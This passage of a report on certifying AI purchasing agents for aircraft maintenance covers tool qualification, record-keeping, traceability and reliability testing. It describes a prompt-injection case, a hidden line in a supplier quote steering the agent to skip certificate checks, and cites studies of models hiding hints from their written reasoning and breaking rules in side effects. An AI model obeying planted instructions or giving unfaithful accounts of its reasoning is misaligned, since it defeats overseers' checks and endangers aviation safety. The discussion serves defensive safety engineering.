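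This method fits the parts agent better than DO-178C's criteria do. If the manufacturer confirms every certificate, the chance of catching a forgery is high and the agent needs little evidence on that point. If the only later check is a mechanic who rereads the same certificate, the chance is low and the agent is at level 3. But the company estimates this chance itself, so it has a reason to be optimistic about its own checks, as with the MOD's risk ratings.

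Both standards predate the use of language models as agents. ISO/IEC 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA. Until the standards body approves the draft, a company can use it as guidance at most.

### EASA's position, task by task

Under EASA's 2026 proposal on AI tools, an approved company would need to qualify a tool only if the company relies on the tool's output for safety and nobody fully and independently verifies that output. Each part of aviation would adapt this test to its own work, and the level of qualification would match the risk. The proposal is not a rule, and EASA does not define "fully" or "independently".

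"Fully" should mean that someone checks every output for everything that affects safety. If a clerk checks one line in ten, 180 of the day's 200 lines go through unverified. "Independently" should mean that the check does not rely on the tool's own work. In Seres's programming example, an AI writes a test that gets its expected answer by running the code being tested, so the test can never fail. The parts agent does something similar if it compares a certificate with an order that contains the agent's own mistake.

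The table applies the filter to the agent's tasks.

| Task | Result of a mistake | Independent check | Does the agent need qualification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiates a price | The company pays too much | None necessary | No, since the task does not affect safety |
| Copies certificate details onto a clerk's screen | The clerk sees a wrong number | The clerk compares every detail with the certificate | No, as long as the clerk really does so |
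| Chooses a supplier | The order goes to a company nobody has vetted | A guard compares each order with the approved list | No, for this mistake |
| Assigns a part to a job | The mechanic gets a similar but wrong part | The mechanic compares the number with the manual | Probably not, for this mistake |
| Accepts a part after the manufacturer confirms the certificate | An unfit part is available for use | The manufacturer's reply, if the company found the contact details itself | Yes, for anything the reply does not cover |
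| Accepts a part with no confirmation | An unfit part is available for use | None, if the mechanic only rereads the certificate | Yes |
| Enters the number of flights a part has left | The part stays in an engine too long | None, if every record comes from the seller | Yes, to the strictest level |

A manufacturer's reply usually covers whether it issued the certificate, but not whether the part has since been damaged or is the one the mechanic asked for. The stores worker and the mechanic can check those points, so the three partial checks together could amount to full verification. The company would have to list what each check covers and look for gaps.

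No current language model could plausibly meet the strictest level for flight counts. The company should have a conventional program subtract the flights already flown from the part's limit, and a clerk check both figures against the original records. The agent could still find the records, which would save much of the time the task takes.

Dividing the work by task also requires keeping the tasks from affecting each other. DO-330 lets a company qualify different functions of one tool to different levels only if it can show that one function cannot interfere with another. An agent that negotiates with a supplier and then accepts the supplier's part in the same run does not meet this requirement, because a hidden instruction in the quote could influence the acceptance. The company would need separate runs with separate logins, and a conventional program to pass only the necessary details between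 them.

### People

The strictest human comparison is with certifying staff, who sign an aircraft back into service after maintenance. To obtain a licence under EU rules, they must pass written exams and gain up to five years of practical experience. For large aircraft, they also train on the specific type. Their employer then assesses them and issues an authorisation that lists the work they may sign for. To keep the authorisation, they need recent experience and regular further training. The regulator can suspend the licence, and a knowingly false signature can be a crime.

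A stores clerk who accepts parts does not usually need this licence, since the employer decides who is competent to do the job. But the limits on an authorisation are a good model for an agent. The company could first authorise the parts agent to accept only cabin fittings from ten known issuers, have a clerk check all its work for three months, and add engine parts only if the results are good enough. The authorisation could also lapse after a period without use, and any clerk could be able to suspend it.

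Exams carry over less well to AI agents. An examiner can test a mechanic on a small sample of questions because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how a fuel pump works will almost certainly notice that a page is missing from its certificate. A language model may pass the same exam and still overlook the missing page. It may also have seen the questions during training, in which case the exam measures its memory of the answers.

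A sample of the actual work is a better exam for an agent. Before the parts agent accepts its first part, the company could test it on 10,000 certificates from its archive, far more than it could reasonably ask a human candidate to check. The test would predict the agent's accuracy on similar certificates reasonably well, but it would be less good at predicting conduct, such as whether the agent would skip a check when a delivery is late. The agent's own account of what it would do is even weaker evidence, because Seres warns that reasoning models are very good at convincing users that their output is correct.

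Copies of an agent also share the same faults, whereas people differ from one another. Suppose 2% of the company's 50,000 lines a year, or 1,000 lines, come with an unusual certificate layout, and five clerks share the work equally. If one clerk misreads the layout, about 200 lines go wrong, and a colleague may notice the mistake. If the agent misreads it, all 1,000 can go wrong, and other companies that use the same model may have the same problem without knowing it. But the company can correct the agent's fault everywhere at once, and good records would let it find every affected part, which is difficult after a clerk has been misreading the layout for a year.

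A shared fault also makes it harder to say who is responsible. An employer can retrain or dismiss a careless clerk, and a court can imprison a dishonest one, but none of these remedies applies to an agent. The maintenance company remains responsible for the parts it accepts, but it cannot correct the model, only stop using it. The model's developer could correct it, but may have no duty to tell other customers about the fault. Aviation rules already solve this problem for aircraft by requiring the company responsible for the design to report dangerous defects and allowing the regulator to order every operator to fix them. Until similar rules exist for models, a maintenance company's contract should at least require its vendor to report faults that other customers find.

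### Organisations

Approval of a maintenance company covers the procedures, staff and safety management that Part 145 requires, and inspectors usually audit all of these over a two-year cycle. The company can lose its approval immediately over a serious finding, but is given a deadline to correct a lesser one. It also has to control its suppliers, because it remains responsible for what it buys from them.

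This approach needs no new rule, and it puts responsibility on people who can change how the agent works. It also covers the parts of the process that software standards leave out, such as whether a clerk has enough time to check the agent's output and what happens when a mechanic reports a bad part.

However, an audit shows that the company has a suitable procedure and follows it in the cases the inspector checks. It does not measure how often an agent misreads a certificate. Approved companies have also made the kinds of mistake an agent could make. Boeing had FAA approval to build aircraft throughout the ten years when its staff struggled to follow the instruction on removal records. Regulators approve airlines and maintenance companies too, and some of them bought AOG's parts.

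Supplier control is also weak for a rented model. A maintenance company can visit a workshop that overhauls its pumps, inspect the tools and read the staff records. It is unlikely to get the same access to a large AI developer, for which it is a minor customer. It can ask for test results and notice of changes, but it has few ways to check what it receives.

Some companies may organise several agents like a department, with one that buys, one that checks certificates and one that audits the results. In a human department, separate roles help because a second person may notice what the first one missed, and would have to join in a fraud for it to succeed. If all three agents run on the same model, their work would not be an independent check, because they may misread the same certificate in the same way. Using different models would help, although models that learned from similar text may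 still make some of the same mistakes.

### The best combination

The best starting point is to approve the organisation and use tool qualification to decide what evidence each task needs. The approval makes the company responsible for the agent's work as a whole. EASA's filter then separates the tasks that someone else fully verifies from those for which the company needs evidence about the agent itself. DO-178C suits the guards but not the language model. The company should borrow the limited authorisation used in licensing people, but not the assumption that a candidate who passes an exam has good general judgement.

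For a fuel pump, the company's procedure would name a manager responsible for the agent and list the tasks it may do. The agent would find the pump, compare quotes and read the certificate. A guard built to DO-178C's principles would block acceptance until the stores worker had recorded the damage check and the manufacturer had confirmed the certificate. A clerk would then compare the part number with the mechanic's original request. The agent would do most of the reading and writing, but no safety-related result would rely on it alone, so under EASA's proposal the agent may need no qualification for this work.

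This arrangement saves less money than an agent that accepts parts by itself, since the company still pays the clerk and has to wait for the manufacturer. That is a fair objection for low-risk parts such as cabin fittings. For those, the company could drop the confirmation and qualify the agent to something like TQL-5 by testing it on the company's own certificates. It should not do this for engine parts yet, because the TQL-5 evidence would have to replace several checks, and under DO-330 it is meant to replace only one.

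The arrangement also lets the company decide which of its own checks count as full and independent, and the company has a financial reason to judge them leniently. The regulator could reduce this problem by asking for the list of tasks and checks before the agent starts work. An inspector could judge the list without understanding language models.

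## What would have to be traceable?

Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement, part or decision back to its origin and forward to its effects. Aircraft maintenance companies already do much of this for parts and the people who work on them. If an unfit pump turns up on an aircraft, the company can usually find out who made it, who sold it and which mechanic installed it. If an agent accepted the pump, the company also needs to know which version of the agent did so, what it had read and who had authorised it.

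### Four kinds of traceability

Traceability from requirement to test shows that someone has checked each thing the agent must do. A language model has no code for a particular requirement, so each requirement has to be traced directly to test results. For the requirement "reject a certificate whose part number differs from the order", the company could change the part numbers on 300 archived certificates and record that the agent rejected 298 of them. The two failures also have to be traceable to this requirement, so that someone can decide to have a guard compare the numbers instead. They might go unnoticed if they only lowered an overall score to 99%.

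Tracing a part to its maker protects against counterfeits. SAE International's *AS9100D* (2016), the quality standard for aviation, space and defence companies, requires a process for preventing the use of counterfeit parts and advises companies to consider requiring traceability to the original or authorised manufacturer. Boeing's *Aerospace Composite Center Quality Requirements Rev AD* is stricter about raw materials, requiring suppliers to show where the original ingot came from and forbidding them to remove an earlier supplier's name to disguise who has owned the material.

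An agent would break this chain if it copied only the latest seller's details into the stock record and discarded the older documents, which identify the previous owners. The company should therefore keep every original document and use the agent's summary only as an index to the originals. Documents in a complete chain can still be false, as AOG's invented shipping memos were, so the company also has to confirm the important links with the manufacturers.

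Tracing a decision to an authority shows who was entitled to make it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that people are responsible by default, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the company has arranged for someone to be. For the parts agent, the record should link the acceptance to the agent's login, the login to the procedure that allows the task, and the procedure to the manager responsible for it.

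Tracing a result to the agent's configuration shows exactly what produced it. The configuration includes the model version, instructions, tools, any saved notes and guards. If one version misreads a certificate layout, a record of the configuration behind each result lets the company find every part that version accepted. Workshops keep similar records for measuring tools, so that if a torque wrench turns out to be faulty, they can find the bolts tightened with it. Tracing an agent's results is harder if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone.

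### What companies must keep

AS9100D is fairly general about records. Companies must keep evidence that their products meet the requirements, protect it from unintended changes, and maintain a register of suppliers with the approval status and scope of each. The standard sets no general retention period. The US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center warned in its *Space and Launch Requirements Addendum to AS9100D Quality Management Systems* (2018) that companies may leave out good military practice, because the standard lists what a quality system must include but not how to do it. For an agent, this flexibility is helpful because a company can add model versions to its records without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

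AS9100D's successor, IA9100, will replace the separate American, European and Asian versions of the standard. It builds on the general quality standard ISO 9001, whose new edition came out on 16 September 2026 (ANSI, *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available*, 2026). In August, Lube expected IA9100 in late 2026 or early 2027, with more on information security, counterfeit parts and suppliers (*EN 9100 on the Verge of Change*, 2026). Lube's list of priorities for the new edition does not include AI. IA9100 does not appear to have come out by early December, when Halldale's *AS9100 Certification Opens Global Aerospace Supply Chain* reported that the Turkish company HAVELSAN was earning certification to AS9100D.

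Maintenance law is more specific. UK CAA's *145.A.55 Record-keeping* requires a company to keep all records that prove it met the requirements for releasing an aircraft or component. If the agent's check of a certificate is part of that proof, the log of that check probably belongs among these records. The company must be able to retrieve the records and must protect them from damage, alteration and theft. Sofema's *Concerning Maintenance Records I.A.W. EASA Part 145.A.55* shows that the EU wording is similar.

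| Rules | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| UK maintenance | Detailed maintenance records and release certificates | 3 years after release |
| UK maintenance | Contracts with subcontractors, and records of the management system | 5 years |
| UK maintenance | Staff qualifications, training and experience | Employment plus 3 years |
| US repair stations | Records of the work | 2 years after release |
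| US production | Quality records | 5 years, or 10 for critical components |

These periods may be too short for an agent's records. The AOG fraud went undetected for about four years, so a company that fitted one of the first parts straight away and kept its records for only three years would have deleted them before the fraud was discovered. A wrong flight count can stay hidden even longer. It would be safer to keep the agent's records until three years after the part leaves service. Storage is cheap enough for this, because if each purchase line takes up 5 megabytes, mostly scans, 50,000 lines a year come to 250 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

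### Whether an agent may sign

An agent cannot sign an aircraft back into service, because the staff who do this need a licence that only a person can hold. Sofema's *EASA Part 145 Certification of Maintenance Audit EASA.145.A.50* (2021) quotes the EU rule, under which authorised certifying staff issue the release certificate on the company's behalf.

American rules lead to the same result. Under the eCFR, the US government's online version of its regulations, a maintenance entry must include the signature, certificate number and kind of certificate of the person who approves the work. An agent has no certificate number to enter. The eCFR's *§ 43.5 Approval for return to service after maintenance* bars anyone from approving the aircraft's return to service until the entry exists. FAA's *AC 43-9D* (2025) says that whoever does the work makes the entry, while the aircraft's owner or operator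 keeps the records. An agent could draft the description of the work or file the finished entry, but a qualified person would still have to sign it.

Accepting a pump into stock is different because it does not release an aircraft. Companies often mark this kind of step with a stamp, an electronic signature or a password, which AS9100D calls "acceptance authority media". Advisera, which publishes guides to such standards, says a mark must show that an activity is complete and who did it. An agent's own electronic mark could arguably meet this requirement if the company's procedure defines what the mark means. The agent should never use a clerk's stamp or login, because the record would then name a person who may not have seen the certificate. Even a genuine signature proves little if the signer checked only other signatures, as the inspector did before the Alaska Airlines door plug blew out.

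A digital signature on a log file shows that nobody has altered the file since a particular key signed it. This is useful, but it does not show that anyone with authority approved the pump.

The record also has to distinguish the agent's work from the clerk's. Seres warns that without such tracking, teams cannot tell which documents a person wrote and which came from an AI. In purchasing, the agent and the clerk will both contribute to much of the work. Suppose the agent fills in a serial number, and the clerk corrects one digit and approves the part. The company should keep the agent's version, the correction and the approval as separate entries, and record when the clerk opened the certificate. If a clerk approved 40 parts in a minute without opening any certificates, the agent effectively made those decisions.

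The UK rules on staff records suggest a way to track the agent itself. The company must record the licences of its certifying staff and what each of them may sign. It could keep a similar record for the agent, with its test results, the tasks it may do, and the dates on which the company authorised and withdrew each version.

### Testing whether a record is enough

A company can log everything its agent does and still be unable to answer a simple question about one purchase. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, released a test for this problem in June. It covers eight questions about an agent's decision:

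- Who acted?
- On whose behalf, and who authorised it?
- What did the agent do, and did it stay within its limits?
- Which rule applied?
- What evidence supported the decision?
- Which data, tools and accounts did the agent use?
- Which versions of the model, instructions and tools were running?
- How can someone verify all this?

The test consists of 64 invented cases. Solozobov took eight formats for agent records, such as reasoning logs and signed chains of delegation, and made eight versions of a record in each. One version is complete. In the other seven, a program removed or corrupted something, such as the approval, the applicable rule or the model version. These changes determine whether a record is labelled sufficient (8 records) or insufficient (56), so no human judges were needed.

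Solozobov then compared several automatic methods of judging the records. The overclaim rate is the share of all 64 cases in which a method passes an insufficient record.

| Method | Records passed | Wrongly passed | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass any record that includes a log of the agent's steps | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Pass any record with a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| Pass any record with a signed or tamper-evident entry | 40 | 32 | 50% |
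| Pass a record if four standard types of document are all present | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Pass a record if it meets the detailed rules for its format | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Check each of the eight questions separately | 8 | 0 | 0% |

With signed entries, all eight records that lacked the approval still passed, because a tamper-proof log can preserve an acceptance without showing who authorised it.

Two simpler methods judged whole records just as well as Solozobov's own method, which checks the questions separately. On individual questions, Solozobov's method was right only 56% of the time, and only 25% of the time on what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits.

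The 75% figure also depends on the mix of cases. The check for a log wrongly passed 48 of the 56 insufficient records, or 86%. If half the records had been sufficient, the same error rate would have given an overclaim rate of 43%. The cases are synthetic and the labels come from the author's own rules, so the benchmark cannot show how often real companies' records have these gaps. The eight questions are still a good basis for an audit. Each month, an auditor could pick 20 of the parts agent's purchases at random and try to answer all eight questions from the record alone.

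### A sufficient record for one purchase

Suppose the agent orders a fuel pump, a guard holds the order until the necessary checks are complete, and a clerk gives final approval. The table shows a record that should be enough to answer all eight questions, assuming the company rents its model from a supplier that runs it on remote servers.

| Field | What the record holds | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
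| Request | The mechanic's name, the job, and the part number as the mechanic wrote it | The company |
| Authority | The procedure that allows the agent to do this task, and the responsible manager | The company |
| Permissions | The agent's own login, what it could open that day, its spending limit, and the current list of approved suppliers | The company |
| Model version | The exact version name and settings for every call to the model | The company has the name; only the supplier knows which model file and server software were behind it |
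| Instructions | The full standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and any saved notes | The company, except for text or filters that the supplier adds |
| Documents read | The original quotes and certificate, and the text that the scanning software extracted from them | The company |
| Tool calls | Every search, message and order in sequence, with the exact input and the reply, including failures | The company, except for tools that run on the supplier's servers |
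| Model output | Every answer in full, and any written reasoning | The company, though some suppliers pass on only a summary of the reasoning |
| Checks | The version and result of each guard, the stores worker's damage check, and the manufacturer's reply with the source of its contact details | The company |
| Approver | The clerk's name, what the clerk opened and changed, and the decision | The company |
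| Time | The time of each step, from one clock | The company; the supplier has its own server times |
| Result | The stock entry, the pump's serial number, and later the aircraft it goes into | The company |
| Protection | A fingerprint of each entry, and a copy that the agent cannot reach | The company, ideally with an outside party |

The original files matter because a person and the agent may get different content from the same document. For example, an instruction hidden in a quote appears in the extracted text but not on a printout.

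A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different code. If each entry in a log also includes the fingerprint of the one before it, anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later ones. An administrator with full access could do that, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. Fingerprints can't show whether the contents were true when they were recorded, so a forged certificate would still pass the check.

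The agent should not write its own record. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes an entry and a conventional program decides whether to admit it and how strong it is as evidence. The program gives a low grade to an entry supported only by the model's words, a higher grade to one that refers to a source that exists, and the highest grade to a result the program produced itself. If the parts agent wrote "the manufacturer confirmed the certificate", that entry would stay at the low grade until a conventional program had stored the manufacturer's reply.

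He and colleagues designed the system for agents that judge changes to software. One model's score for spotting bad changes rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Better records may therefore improve an agent's decisions as well as document them, although nobody seems to have tried this with aircraft parts. He and colleagues also point out that a reference shows only that the source exists. An agent could therefore cite the correct box on a part's certificate and still misunderstand it.

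The company can capture almost everything that goes into and comes out of a hosted model, because its own software sends the requests and receives the answers. It depends on the supplier for the rest, and the supplier may delete its logs long before the pump leaves service. The contract should require the supplier to keep those logs for as long as the company keeps its own, or at least to confirm whether anything behind a version name changed between two dates. A small customer may not be able to get either promise.

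Running an openly available model on the company's own computers would close most of this gap. The company could then store the model file, although it still would not know what the developer had trained the model on.

### Repeating a decision

After a failure, engineers normally give the equipment the same input and see whether it fails again. This is less reliable with a language model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports sending a model the same request 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next word. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects tiny rounding errors that can occasionally change which word the model chooses. With modified server software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A company that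 runs its own model can use such software, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't choose the server software.

A single repeat can therefore mislead an investigator. Suppose the agent misreads a blurred digit one time in ten. One repeat will probably give the right digit, making the original mistake look like a one-off. The investigator would need 22 repeats for a 90% chance of seeing the mistake again. The repeats must also use the same model version and instructions because, as Solozobov notes, replaying an old log through a changed model can give a different result.

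Conventional checks don't have this problem. If a manufacturer reports that someone has stolen a batch of blank certificates, the company can write a rule for their serial numbers and run it over every stored record to find the affected parts without using the model. This is another reason to keep the original documents and to have guards do as many of the checks as possible.

### Why a complete log may not explain a decision

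A log shows what the agent read, wrote and did, but not why. Suppose two suppliers offer the same pump at the same price, and the agent picks the one with the slower delivery. The log may contain both quotes, the order and a sentence about the supplier's good reputation. It can't show whether reputation made the difference or the agent favoured the quote it read last. Dykstra makes the same point about security logs, which record events but not their justification or the context that someone left out.

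Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dykstra warns that this text can be incomplete, or unfaithful to the process that produced the answer, so it may not be a reliable explanation for a company to file. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

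Written reasoning is more informative for some tasks than for others. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that models revealed their use of a hint far more often when the hint was too complicated to use without working through it. Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds for the parts agent, its reasoning should be fairly informative when it reconstructs a pump's history from several documents. It would be less informative when the agent judges that a certificate looks genuine, which is the judgement a forger is trying to influence.

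People also give unreliable reasons for their decisions, but an investigator can question a clerk, compare the answers with what colleagues remember, and notice when the clerk seems unsure. Dykstra observes that AI systems write in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. A safety case can use the agent's written reasoning as a clue to what went wrong, but should not rely on it as proof that the agent accepted a part for the right reason.

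Changing the input gives better evidence of a cause. Suppose a quote contained a hidden line stating that the pump needed no further checks, and the agent never asked the manufacturer to confirm the certificate. The company could repeat the task 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. If the agent fails to ask the manufacturer in 15 of the runs with the line and in none of the others, the line almost certainly caused the omissions, even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it. The company can run this experiment only if it has kept the original quote and the full instructions, and the model's supplier still offers the same version.

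## How much testing would show that an agent is reliable enough?

For low-risk parts, a few thousand tests without a mistake may be enough. For parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the company would need hundreds of thousands, and good reason to think the tests resemble future deliveries.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent gets a fraction p of its tasks wrong, and a mistake on one task has no effect on the others. The chance of n correct tasks in a row is then (1 − p)^n. An agent that gets 1% of its tasks wrong has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a mistake. If a tester sees 300 correct tasks and no mistakes, 1% is the "95% upper bound" on the failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would have made a mistake in more than 95% of such tests. The general formula comes from setting the chance of a clean test to 5%:

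- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The real failure rate may be much lower than the bound. If the agent makes one mistake in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it makes two, the bound rises to about 6.3/n.

| Highest acceptable rate of unsafe acceptances | Failure-free lines needed | Time at 50,000 lines a year |
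|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60 years |

A target of one unsafe acceptance in 100,000 lines is not especially strict, since it allows the parts agent to accept one unfit part every two years. But to show that the agent meets it, the company would need six years of use without an unsafe acceptance. If the agent made one in that time, the test would take about nine and a half years. Someone would also have to check every line, because an unfit part that nobody noticed would be counted as a success.

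The company could save time by testing the agent on old purchases. The computing cost is manageable. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) estimates that an office task costs about 36 cents with Claude Fable 5, so 300,000 lines at that price would cost about $107,000. It would be harder to find six years of purchases with known right answers. The company may have kept only three years of release certificates, and any undiscovered forgery would be in the archive as a valid certificate.

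The company can run a smaller test if it concentrates on invalid certificates. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 comes with an invalid certificate. An agent that accepts at most 1% of these will make at most one such mistake in 100,000 deliveries, and a test in which it rejects all of 300 invalid certificates would be enough to show that it meets the 1% limit. But the company would receive only about 50 invalid certificates a year at that rate, so it would have to make most of the test certificates itself. Changing a digit in a part number is a fair way to imitate a clerical error but a poor way to imitate a skilled forgery.

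### Why testing cannot reach aviation's strictest targets

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the FAA's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years of continuous running for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

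Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates doesn't avoid the need for impractical amounts of testing. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing independence at such low failure rates would take too much testing as well.

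Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that an assessor with no other evidence should give a system that has run for some time without failure only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. By this reasoning, after a year without an unsafe acceptance, the parts agent would have about a 50% chance of another such year. They also doubted that adding other kinds of evidence, such as good development practice, to test results could show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours.

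This is partly why DO-178C calls for evidence of how developers wrote and checked the software rather than a measured failure rate. The parts agent does not need to meet the billion-hour target, since most of its mistakes would not cause a crash. But because the company rents its model, it relies more on testing than an aircraft manufacturer does.

### What prior evidence adds

Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor already believed. Normally the assessor has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which is hard to justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that this belief allows.

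Suppose the assessor is already θ sure that the agent's failure rate is at most ε, a very low rate, and wants to know whether it is at most p, the target. In the worst case, a good agent fails at exactly the rate ε, and a bad one fails at a rate only just above p, which makes it hard to catch. After n failure-free lines, the assessor's confidence that the agent meets the target is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

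The table uses a target of one in 100,000 and a prior belief about a rate of one in a million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000 | Failure-free lines needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 75% | 205,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

Strong prior evidence could therefore shorten the test from six years to about 20 months. Weak prior evidence gives no advantage over the rule of three. The comparison is only approximate because the two methods define confidence differently.

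An assessor could reasonably be 90% sure of a guard, because an engineer can read every line of its code. It is hard to see what would justify the same confidence in a language model's judgement of certificates. The company can use this method only where it has good engineering evidence.

### How errors build up over a task

The agent may take many steps to buy and accept one pump. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, it would need to get about 99.95% of steps right.

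These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nothing corrects them. In practice, the agent may notice that a search returned nothing and try again, or a guard may catch a wrong part number. Mistakes also tend to occur together. If the agent misreads a digit at the start, that one mistake may make the next 19 steps wrong too.

A system of several agents can also be less reliable than their individual failure rates suggest, because their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose three agents check each certificate, and each misses 1% of the invalid ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one invalid certificate in a million. If they run on the same model and miss the same certificates, all three will miss one in 100. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents based on the same model often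 failed together, which makes simply multiplying their failure rates invalid. A second check reduces the amount of testing needed only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses.

### Average success and consistency

A reliability figure means little until the company defines failure. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. By this definition, the parts agent succeeds when it sets aside a blurred certificate for a clerk, even though the job is unfinished.

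The best agents now complete simple office tasks almost every time. Styles and Miller ran 24 models on 690 tasks, such as arranging meetings and updating customer records. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of them, whereas GPT-4, the best model in the original 2024 test, completed 43%. Styles and Miller consider the new figure optimistic, because their simulated office is simpler than a real one and models may have seen the published answers during training.

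Agents do worse on longer tasks with company rules, and repeating the tasks shows how much their results vary. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) wrote 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance and staff support, and had each model attempt every task 20 times. A program checked the company's records at the end, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (*BizAgentBench*, 2026) adapted 50 tasks from a payments company's procedures. Their agents had to find the right rules among 789 documents, some out of date, and most models attempted each task three times.

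| Test | Model | Average success | Tasks on which every attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507 business tasks, 20 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| 507 business tasks, 20 attempts each | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| 507 business tasks, 20 attempts each | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| 50 payment tasks, 3 attempts each | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% |
| 50 payment tasks, 3 attempts each | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 26.0% |

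Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the 507 tasks at least once. A vendor could make the model look excellent by showing customers only its successful attempts.

The results also show that repeated attempts at the same task are not independent trials. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, so some tasks are consistently easy for it and others consistently hard. For the rule of three, the 10,140 attempts therefore provide much less evidence than 10,140 different tasks would. The maintenance company could take advantage of this clustering by finding the kinds of certificate the agent always reads correctly and limiting it to those.

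Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from average success. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. High consistency is not enough, because an agent that accepts every forgery is perfectly consistent. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Their measure of overall reliability also includes robustness and how well an agent can predict its own failures, and it improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so the maintenance company should test the agent with requests as mechanics write them. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the company would need current figures for whichever model it uses.

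### How bad the failures are

An average gives equal weight to a late order and an unfit pump. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because good results elsewhere could hide a rare but catastrophic mistake.

Harmful mistakes have become rarer on simple office tasks. Styles and Miller report that GPT-4 took an unintended harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, on 26% of tasks, compared with 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. However, Claude Fable 5 failed on about 16 of the 690 tasks and did something harmful on about 13, which suggests that most of its failures were harmful. This appears to contradict Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

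One of the remaining faults would matter in a stores department. The search tools in the test returned at most five results, and some models assumed there were no others. A parts agent with the same fault might check only five of the six certificates in a delivery and accept the whole delivery.

An agent can also take a harmful action that doesn't show in the final result. Zhao and colleagues describe an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out $60 breaks the rule, even if a refund later restores the balance. The parts agent might accept an unfit seal and reverse the acceptance an hour later, after a mechanic has taken the seal from the shelf. The stock record would still look correct at the end of the day. Claude Opus 5 broke a rule of this kind, or caused a prohibited side effect, in 4% of its runs on the payment tasks, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 5.3%.

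Agents seem particularly bad at stopping when the data don't justify continuing. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality work. In one kind of task, the agent must check that a measuring gauge is consistent enough before it analyses the measurements. The researchers made matching versions of the same decision, some with data that justify continuing and some with data that do not. Across 13 models, agents took the right course 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should not have. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported the result of a check and then ran an analysis that this result ruled out.

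The 19% figure is somewhat harsh, because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Quality experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 agents estimated that the agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. Telling agents they were allowed to stop helped in some cases. One model's score for stopping correctly rose from 23% to 79%, but its score for continuing correctly fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models still scored below 50% for stopping.

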